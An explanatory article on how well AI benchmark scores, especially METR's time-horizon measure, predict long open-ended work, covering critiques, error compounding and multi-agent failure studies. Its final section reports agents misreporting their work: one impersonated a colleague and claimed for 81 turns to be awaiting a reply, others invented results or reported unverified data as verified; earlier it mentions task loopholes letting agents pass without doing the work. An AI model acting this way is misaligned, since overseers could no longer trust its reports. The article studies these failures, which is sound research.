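# AI benchmark scores and long, open-ended work: how well one predicts the other

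## Tasks, projects and what a benchmark score measures

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models. Investors, employers and governments read the scores as a sign of how fast AI is improving and what work it may soon take over. Most benchmark problems resemble the instruction "cut this clip to 60 seconds and add the supplied voice-over". Much paid work is closer to "make a film people want to watch". AI systems now pass many tests like the clip task, but researchers disagree about how well those results predict success at open-ended work like making the film.

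The clip is a *task*, a piece of work with a stated goal, supplied materials and a known way to tell whether it is complete. The editor receives the footage and the recording, and anyone with a stopwatch and headphones can check the result. The film is a *project*, a longer piece of work made of many dependent parts, and its makers settle the goals of some parts only as they go. For example, what the last scene has to achieve depends on how the earlier ones turned out. The film is also *underspecified*, because the instruction leaves out part of what the audience will judge it by. It gives no length, genre or audience, and the client could not write a full list of requirements even if the director asked for one.

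An *agent* is an AI model that acts in steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or editing software. To cut the clip, an agent might open the file, read its length, pick the cuts, run the editing program, inspect the output and try again. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the scaffold and the model together. This matters a good deal in visual work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe a scaffold built on the Linux operating system, where Photoshop does not run, so the model has to use a less capable program. A poor picture from such a setup is partly due to the software available to the model.

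There are two basic ways to score the result. An *automatic check* is a test that a program can run, such as a script that reads the clip's duration and compares its soundtrack with the supplied recording. A *holistic judgement* is a person's verdict on whether the whole result would be acceptable, made without a fixed checklist. The film has to be scored mostly this way. A newer method, between the two, uses a second AI model to grade the work against written criteria. Anthropic's engineers list the trade-offs. Automatic checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form. AI graders can handle open-ended output but need regular comparison with human verdicts. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

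Even the clip takes some judgement to grade. Descript tests its video-editing agent on whether it avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. A script can check much of the first two, but a duration check would pass a clip that ends at exactly 60 seconds in the middle of a sentence, which would annoy the client.

Interpreting a score also requires a comparison, such as a *human baseline*, which is the time people take or the quality they reach on the same work. To get the times, researchers have experts do the tasks or ask freelancers how long an old job took them. Asking freelancers is cheaper but depends on their honesty and memory. Some measures build directly on such baselines. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a stated probability. An *automation rate* is the share of projects in which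 judges find the AI's result at least as good as the paid professional's.

### How a benchmark is made

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon nobody can measure directly. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the stored one. Researchers then use the score to support a claim about mathematical reasoning. Someone designing a benchmark of video editing would follow much the same steps, and at each step would have good reasons to test models on editing a clip rather than a whole film.

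The builder of a benchmark first chooses its tasks. Anthropic's engineers advise using only tasks that two experts, working separately, would both pass or both fail, because ambiguity in a task adds noise to the score. This rule keeps the clip, since two editors will agree about it, but excludes the film, about which two critics may well disagree. Cost also favors short tasks, since a builder can afford hundreds of runs of a ten-minute job but perhaps only one run of a job that takes weeks. Builders also tend to use whatever tasks are at hand, which is called convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Exam writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result is weak evidence about performance on larger numbers. Clips from an editing course would have a similar bias, since a teacher has already thrown away the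 unusable footage.

Next the builder fixes the inputs by putting all the necessary material in a folder with one written instruction, so that every system starts from the same place. Brand and Burnham call this a one-shot interaction, in which the system reads a single prompt, does the work and hands in its output. A working editor would phone the client, show a rough cut and learn from the reaction. She would also know something about the client's other videos and what the company never allows on screen. Making the test fairer simplifies the task further. In an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, reviewers found that an instruction could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the scoring program checked only one location. An agent could do the job and still fail. The obvious fix is to name the location in the instruction, which makes the test fairer but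 less like the briefs that clients write.

The benchmark's builder then needs a scorer. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes how SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, runs tests that came with the human programmer's own solution. Such tests run quickly, need no reviewer and can be reused for the next model. But METR's researchers note that nobody can easily write one for the quality of documentation, which is ordinary prose. For the clip, a builder can write checks for duration, file format and the presence of the voice-over. The rhythm of the cutting has no obvious check, so it tends to be left out of the score, though the client still cares about it.

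A task that is specified precisely enough to score is also specified precisely enough to train on. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, regard this as a main reason why benchmarks can overstate ability. Much current training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass some check. AI systems are therefore likely to improve fastest on the sort of work that benchmarks already contain, even if no developer trains on the test questions themselves.

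Finally, the builder averages the results, usually into the share of tasks passed. This is sensible for sixty unrelated clips, because a system that passes 90% of them has delivered 54 usable clips. The same average over sixty scenes of one film could mean a film that nobody can follow, if the six bad scenes are essential to the plot. An average also doesn't show how consistent a system is. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds from the chance that all *k* succeed. If *p* is the chance of success on each independent attempt, these are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three attempts, they are about 98% and 42%. The higher figure is relevant to an editor who can make three versions and keep the best, and the lower to a broadcaster who needs three good episodes in a row.

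A test that many laboratories can repeat cheaply has to look something like this. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, considers automated benchmarks most effective for work that is structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less effective where the work is subjective or a person takes part in it. The usual design is also under strain because models have caught up with it. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes that design as text-only problems that are easy to grade and that experts can do in several hours, and it advises benchmark builders to give up at least one of those conditions.

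The remaining problem is *external validity*, or how far a test result holds outside the test. Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, claims only that a model that solves a benchmark without cheating can do tasks like the ones in it. On Epoch AI's podcast, he says that listeners are responsible for any wider conclusion they draw. His colleague Tom Adamczewski finds this hard to apply because it is unclear which tasks count as "like" those in the benchmark. He says that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer graduate-level science questions to change the economy far more than it did, and he suspects that it may not be possible to capture long, messy work in a benchmark at all. Burnham replies that people expected too much of benchmarks, and that the money since invested in AI suggests the scores did point to something large.

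A benchmark score can also understate what an agent could do with a little help. Kapoor and colleagues observe that an agent able to do a job may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

### Five properties of the work

People often describe the film as "long", "complex" or "realistic" and leave it there. Those words cover at least five properties, which can occur separately:

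- **Length** is the time a skilled person would need.
- **Missing specification** is the part of the goal that the instruction leaves out.
- **Difficulty of checking** is the effort and expertise it takes to reach a verdict that others would share.
- **Dependence between parts** is the degree to which a choice in one place limits the choices elsewhere.
- **Need for outside context or other people** covers facts, permissions and preferences that are not in the folder.

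The film has all five properties and the clip has almost none, so comparing them is a poor way to tell which property causes trouble. Other jobs separate the properties better.

| Job | Length | Missing specification | Hard to check | Dependent parts | Outside context or people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the clip | Minutes | Very little | No | Few | No |
| Rebuild a program to match the original | Weeks | Very little | No | Many | No |
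| Plan a weekend trip | An hour or two | A lot | Only the traveller can judge | Some | The traveller's tastes |
| Arrange a child's summer | Days, in short bursts | Some | Partly | Many | Several families |
| Make the film | Months | A lot | Yes | Many | Yes |

Rebuilding an existing program is an example of long but well-specified work. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to write its own version of a command-line program without seeing the source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, and can run that copy on any input, so it never has to guess what its own version should do. One target is a converter for CommonMark, an exact definition of the Markdown text format. The existing converter has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses, and stresses that it is a guess, that an experienced engineer without AI would need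 several weeks to reproduce it.

Planning a weekend trip is the opposite case, a short task that is vaguely specified. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* quotes Jack Morris's joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. The hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is about as hard to prove as anything in mathematics, but it can be stated in one line, and judging a proof doesn't depend on taste. A trip planner has to find out whether the traveller minds an early flight or a long walk, and the traveller may not know until they see the plan.

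Planning a child's summer also involves other people. Most of the requirements, such as camp dates, age limits and holidays, are easy to understand once the planner has them. But they are scattered among parents, friends and carers, so the planner has to decide whom to ask, when to follow up and when to assume an answer.

Missing specification and difficulty of checking are the easiest pair to confuse, though a task can have one without the other. The goal "make a film that sells a million tickets" is easy to check but leaves open what the director should shoot. A software project may have detailed written standards for its documentation and still need an experienced reader to decide whether a page meets them.

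The distinction matters in practice because the two problems have different remedies. When the specification is incomplete, the client can fill some of the gaps by writing a better brief, or the agent can ask questions. Neither helps much if the agent loses track of its own earlier decisions in the third week. An experiment that lengthens the work but keeps the instructions exact can reveal this loss of track, but it can't show how well an agent handles an incomplete specification.

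### Finishing, helping and reaching users

"Can AI make films?" could mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To test whether an AI can finish the work alone, researchers give an agent the brief, leave it to work and judge what it hands in. Kapoor and colleagues would let a person clear obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, provided the researchers record every intervention. But if the person also chooses the best take or rewrites the ending, the agent has not done the work alone.

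An AI agent that could never complete a film might still help an editor finish sooner by saving her a week of sorting footage. Another agent might produce an impressive rough cut but slow her down, if finding and repairing its mistakes takes longer than cutting the scenes herself. To measure whether AI helps people finish sooner, researchers have to compare people who have it with similar people who don't, and count the time spent on instructions, checking and repair. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with top scores on current tests of office and freelance work would mostly change jobs by having people do less of the execution and more of the planning, delegating and checking.

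Faster work on one task may not lead to more finished work reaching users. If editors work twice as fast, the number of films that people watch will not double unless someone also finances, clears, distributes and promotes the extra films. Audiences also have limited free time. Faster editing may just leave more films waiting for the next step. Researchers can look for an effect in records of releases, sales and use, but these change for many reasons besides AI. The evidence may also arrive late, since Kapoor and colleagues expect the spread of AI through the economy to lag behind what the systems can do.

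## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by the length of human tasks

Length is the easiest of these five properties to quantify, and METR has built the most widely shared chart of AI progress around it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon, which the chart plots. METR later added newer models. A score of 70% on one test is hard to compare with 70% on another, and models reach near-top scores on new tests ever faster. Hours of human work are a more familiar unit, and they let one chart include both GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and models that can complete tasks thousands of times longer.

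### Timing people, running agents and fitting a curve

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, nearly all about software and all scored by a program. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to convert data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples. The last seven are machine learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

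The researchers recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They drew on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one engineer finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

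Each agent then attempts each task about eight times. The researchers turn every result into a pass or a fail. Where the scoring program gives points, they set the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the *h* and *β* that best match the recorded passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.

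Suppose an agent has an *h* of two hours and a *β* of 0.6, which is about the average on METR's tasks. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives a task length of 24 minutes, about five times shorter than *h*. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

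The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

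The researchers trust the growth rate more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If the sample contains too many tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the growth rate hardly changes.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. It adds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

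The people METR times are also newcomers to the work. METR writes each task to be self-contained, so that neither the engineer nor the agent needs to know a project's history. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less. Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a contractor's two-hour job would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. An employer who assumes that "two hours" refers to an employee who knows the code would greatly overestimate what the agent can do.

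The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent may always pass some of them and always fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a third of the tasks are out of an agent's reach, no number of retries will raise its success rate much past two thirds. If it instead had an independent 50% chance on each attempt at every task, three attempts would give at least one success in 87.5% of cases.

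METR does not count a task as longer because it repeats the same kind of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. By this rule, the sixty unrelated clips are sixty short tasks. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A long horizon therefore shows some ability to handle parts that depend on each other, although the goal stays fixed and explicit throughout.

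### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidier than most work, and they tried to measure how much this mattered. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are features more common in hard real-world work than in tests. These include whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited, and whether the environment changes while the agent works.

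Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the cleaner half, and the researchers found no plateau in either. This is fairly good evidence that messiness lowers the time horizon without stopping its growth, at least over the range tested. That range is narrow, however, because it includes only tasks that a program can score and leaves out work that only a person can judge.

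The researchers also read a sample of failed runs. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, and OpenAI's later o1 in only 2 of 32. The most common fault in o1's failures was instead giving up too early, with 16 cases. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find information for themselves.

In July 2025 METR extended the comparison beyond its own tasks, using nine benchmarks with public scores. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming between 50 and 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. For visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, an agent that could do programming tasks that take a person 100 minutes could only do computer-use tasks that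 take a person one to two and a half minutes. The growth rate was similar, so computer use was about two years behind. This gap would matter for an agent editing a film in software designed for a mouse.

Poor tools for operating a computer may explain some of that gap. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR's researchers doubt that this explains the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure. Their estimate for OSWorld is also rough, because they had only overall scores and had to assume the same *β* as on METR's tasks. Tesla's self-driving software, for which they used a different method, improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

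The method broke down in video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, which is almost meaningless as a measure of ability. A question about an hour-long video may concern only a few moments in it, so the extra footage adds little work. METR's researchers decided not to report a horizon where doubling the length of a task barely changed the odds of failure. They also found that the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether o1 would fail it. Length doesn't predict failure on complete freelance projects either.

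METR acknowledges that all these benchmarks except the driving data are easy to train for. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, are almost absent from them.

### Longer tasks in 2026

By the end of 2025 the leading models were close to the top of METR's scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's inventors, discusses this figure. Only 14 of the original tasks took people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 31 tasks of that length and 228 tasks in total. METR also fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. On the new set, horizons since 2023 had doubled about every 4.3 months.

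In February, METR (2026) described the new task set as already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because researchers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which success falls to half, and they had very few longer ones.

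With so little data at the top, choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. In March METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on these tasks.

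METR responded with a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year.

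The November update also includes work that depends on judgement. In one task, models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers assess the designs. This is close to METR's own daily work, and much of the difficulty is deciding what is worth measuring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

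These ratings show improvement, but METR can't turn them into a doubling time as it does for the coding tasks. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes long tasks with checkable answers. For work like the film, METR has a few examples and can tell that AI is improving, but this is much weaker evidence of how fast. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

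### Objections and METR's replies

One objection comes from Epoch AI, which asked in 2025 why, if agents could do some hour-long tasks, there was no "ten-minute AGI" that could take over every ten-minute piece of office work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Epoch AI answered partly that METR's tasks cover a narrow field and that succeeding half the time is too unreliable. It also argued that real tasks come bundled together. A film editor may spend ten minutes trimming a scene, but doing it well depends on knowing what the director said on Monday and which shots the next scene needs. Explaining all this to an agent could take longer than trimming the scene.

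METR largely agrees. Its page lists reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The hours measure how long a person with little context would take, the tasks are mostly software, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also reports that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Its researchers defend the horizon as a measure of progress on self-contained tasks, which is a narrower claim than many readers take from the chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce.

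Transformer also criticises the tasks as unrealistic and notes that about 34% of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which a model could have seen in training. METR's experiment on its own software partly answers this, since those changes were not public and the agents still performed about as the contractors' times predicted. But the experiment was small and can't show how much public solutions raised scores elsewhere.

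A business that hands over a thousand jobs usually can't accept the 500 failures that come with 50% reliability, or even the 200 that come with 80%. For the imaginary agent with a two-hour horizon, the curve reaches 95% success for tasks of about four minutes and 99% for tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow the same trend as those at 50% and 80%.

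If that is right, the main difference between high reliability and 50% reliability on tasks of a given length is that high reliability comes later. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about eight months, and the 99% horizon in a little over two years. These figures assume that the logistic curve holds far from the middle, where METR has little data. A model in which errors compound at a constant rate over a task gives different figures.

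The human times are uncertain too. Roughly half of the timed attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and METR leaves them out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November to see how much such choices matter. A task that many engineers failed is probably harder than the times from successful attempts suggest, so counting the failures increases its estimated length. This raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between engineers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

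METR left out the failures because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model. The reanalysis also supports METR's advice to trust the trend more than the individual values. One possible bias could still affect the trend, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test it. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

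The most technical criticism is of METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drop this assumption by replacing log *t* with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They fit a single spline for all 26 AI models and 228 tasks. METR had tried splines before without improving on the simpler formula, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model.

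The shared curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat because tasks that take people that long were, on average, about equally hard for the AI models. A slightly better model can therefore pass many of these tasks at once, and its horizon jumps. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. GPT-4-era models are affected most, and some of their corrected horizons lie outside METR's original confidence intervals.

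Nguyen and Fithian tested their version on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting, and it predicted the results better than the simpler formula on all 12 of their measures. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates of each model's general ability, which they did not convert into human time, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling. So METR's chart may be a good record of how fast models are improving on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are somewhat wrong.

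The labels matter more as the tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect tasks longer than those in the 228-task set to follow the straight line. If the curve were flat again beyond one day, a small improvement could extend a model's horizon from days to weeks, but if it were unusually steep, the horizon might hardly move while the models kept getting better.

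## Why performance falls over many steps: errors, recovery and lost context

METR's curve shows that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not why. The reason matters to anyone extending the trend to a project like the film. If small errors accumulate, an agent that makes fewer of them or checks its work better could handle far longer tasks. But if an agent's earlier work makes its later work harder, good results on short tasks are much weaker evidence that it can do long ones.

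### Small errors over many steps

In the simplest model, a task is a chain of *n* steps. The agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is then *p*^*n*. If *p* is 99%, the agent completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts and a 500-step task in 0.7%.

If the agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do any harm, each step causes a permanent error with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), and the chance of success over *n* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))^*n*. Repairing nine errors in ten cuts permanent errors from one step in 100 to one in 1,000.

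| Steps | Success with no repair | Success with nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

A test made of single steps would barely separate these two agents, though only one of them is much use for a 500-step job.

None of the model's assumptions hold in real work. Some steps are harder than others, some errors are harmless, and one bad plan can spoil fifty steps. But researchers can still compare the model's prediction with METR's results.

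### Is the failure rate constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) assumed that an agent working on METR's tasks has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the work. The agent's success rate on a task that takes a person time *t* is then *S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*), where the half-life *h* is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. Setting *S* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*.

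Ord found that this curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The 80% horizons that METR published are shorter than it predicts, however:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | Published 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |
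| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 52 minutes | About 30 minutes |

No single row is conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon, for example, runs from 9 to 80 minutes, which includes the prediction. But the gap is in the same direction for model after model. A constant failure rate would make 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. Agents do worse than predicted on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

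Agents may become more reliable as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that survives the early decisions has a sound plan. Ord adopted this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropping the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), in which *s* sets the time scale and a *k* below 1 means that the failure rate falls with time. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, and most were near 0.6. A *k* of 0.7 would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, almost exactly the published figure.

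Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty would produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, whatever their length. The agent's chance of success halves with every eight hours a task would take a human if the task is easy, and with every 30 minutes if it is hard. Its failure rate stays constant during each task, yet its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy half, which makes its failure rate seem to fall. METR's finding that GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others suggests that such differences in difficulty are large.

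Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a success curve alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a METR-style curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same failure rate. The task length at which two runs *both* succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon. It should be less than half if the failure rate falls, and more than half if it rises.

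Zhao applied this test to METR's two public sets of results, which contain 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model's 95% interval was entirely in the range of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older set, the intervals from runs in separate batches were all entirely in the range of a rising rate. The newer set is less clear. Results for nine of its ten strongest models pointed to a rise when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when he kept only those that METR had timed with people. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. An apparent rise might just mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does.

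So the mismatch in the table is good evidence against one constant failure rate for all tasks, but poor evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work. The choice of curve also changes the estimated 99% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the estimate is about 104 seconds at a constant failure rate, 36 seconds on the logistic curve used earlier and 6 seconds on a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6. Ord considers horizons at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

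### Comparing a long run with its own parts

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct comparison. For example, an agent might complete each of the four repairs in a coding job 80% of the time when it starts from correct code. If the results are independent, it should complete all four 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, so compounding alone would explain a fall from 80% to 41%. If the agent completes the whole job only 10% of the time, compounding doesn't explain the further drop from 41%.

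Their method has three steps. Researchers first divide the job into stages that a program can check. They then start the agent at each stage with the earlier stages correctly done, and measure its chance of passing, *q*ᵢ. Multiplying these chances gives the expected success rate. Last, they let the same agent, with the same scaffold, do the whole job without resets. The *horizon residual* is

Γ = ln(*P*_expected / *P*_observed)

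In the example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted from its results on the separate parts of the task. A residual near zero means that compounding alone can explain the fall. A negative residual means that the agent did better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it went back and fixed an error.

A falling curve can't replace this measurement because at least three problems produce one, and only the third is a weakness specific to long runs. First, more stages give ordinary errors more chances to occur. Second, longer jobs may contain harder stages. Third, the accumulated work, such as a cluttered transcript or a half-broken codebase, may make a stage harder than it would be from a clean start.

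Even a large residual doesn't identify the cause, and its size depends on how researchers set up the stages. An agent given a clean start at "update the data model" learns that the data model needs updating, which it might not have worked out alone. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable setups could give residuals with opposite signs, in which case they would report no firm conclusion. They propose the measure but don't calculate it for any real agent, and they found no earlier study that carried out the full procedure. The measure also suits software better than the film, whose scenes have no automated test to run before the next one begins.

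Two benchmarks compare how agents do on separate tasks with how they do when each task builds on their earlier work. Peng and colleagues report that ChainSWE has agents fix 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains. Average accuracy per bug was 58.9% when agents started each bug from correct code, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from a correct start. SWE-Milestone has agents build up a codebase through a series of milestones. Agents scored about 80% or higher on separate milestones, but the best score in a continuous run was 38%. Some of the drop on SWE-Milestone may be compounding, since a late milestone can depend on several earlier ones. ChainSWE gives stronger evidence of a loss beyond compounding, because it scores the same bug from both starting points.

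### Where errors enter, and what agents do about them

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs. In one, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

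The main study examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer research questions. It identified the earliest error that led to each failure, where that error surfaced, and whether anything in the record contradicted it. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of these errors, and invented facts or results for 26%.

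In 68 runs, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in seven. In 41 runs an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms at those distances as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully corrected the faulty belief or plan. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the assumption behind it, so the same problem recurred.

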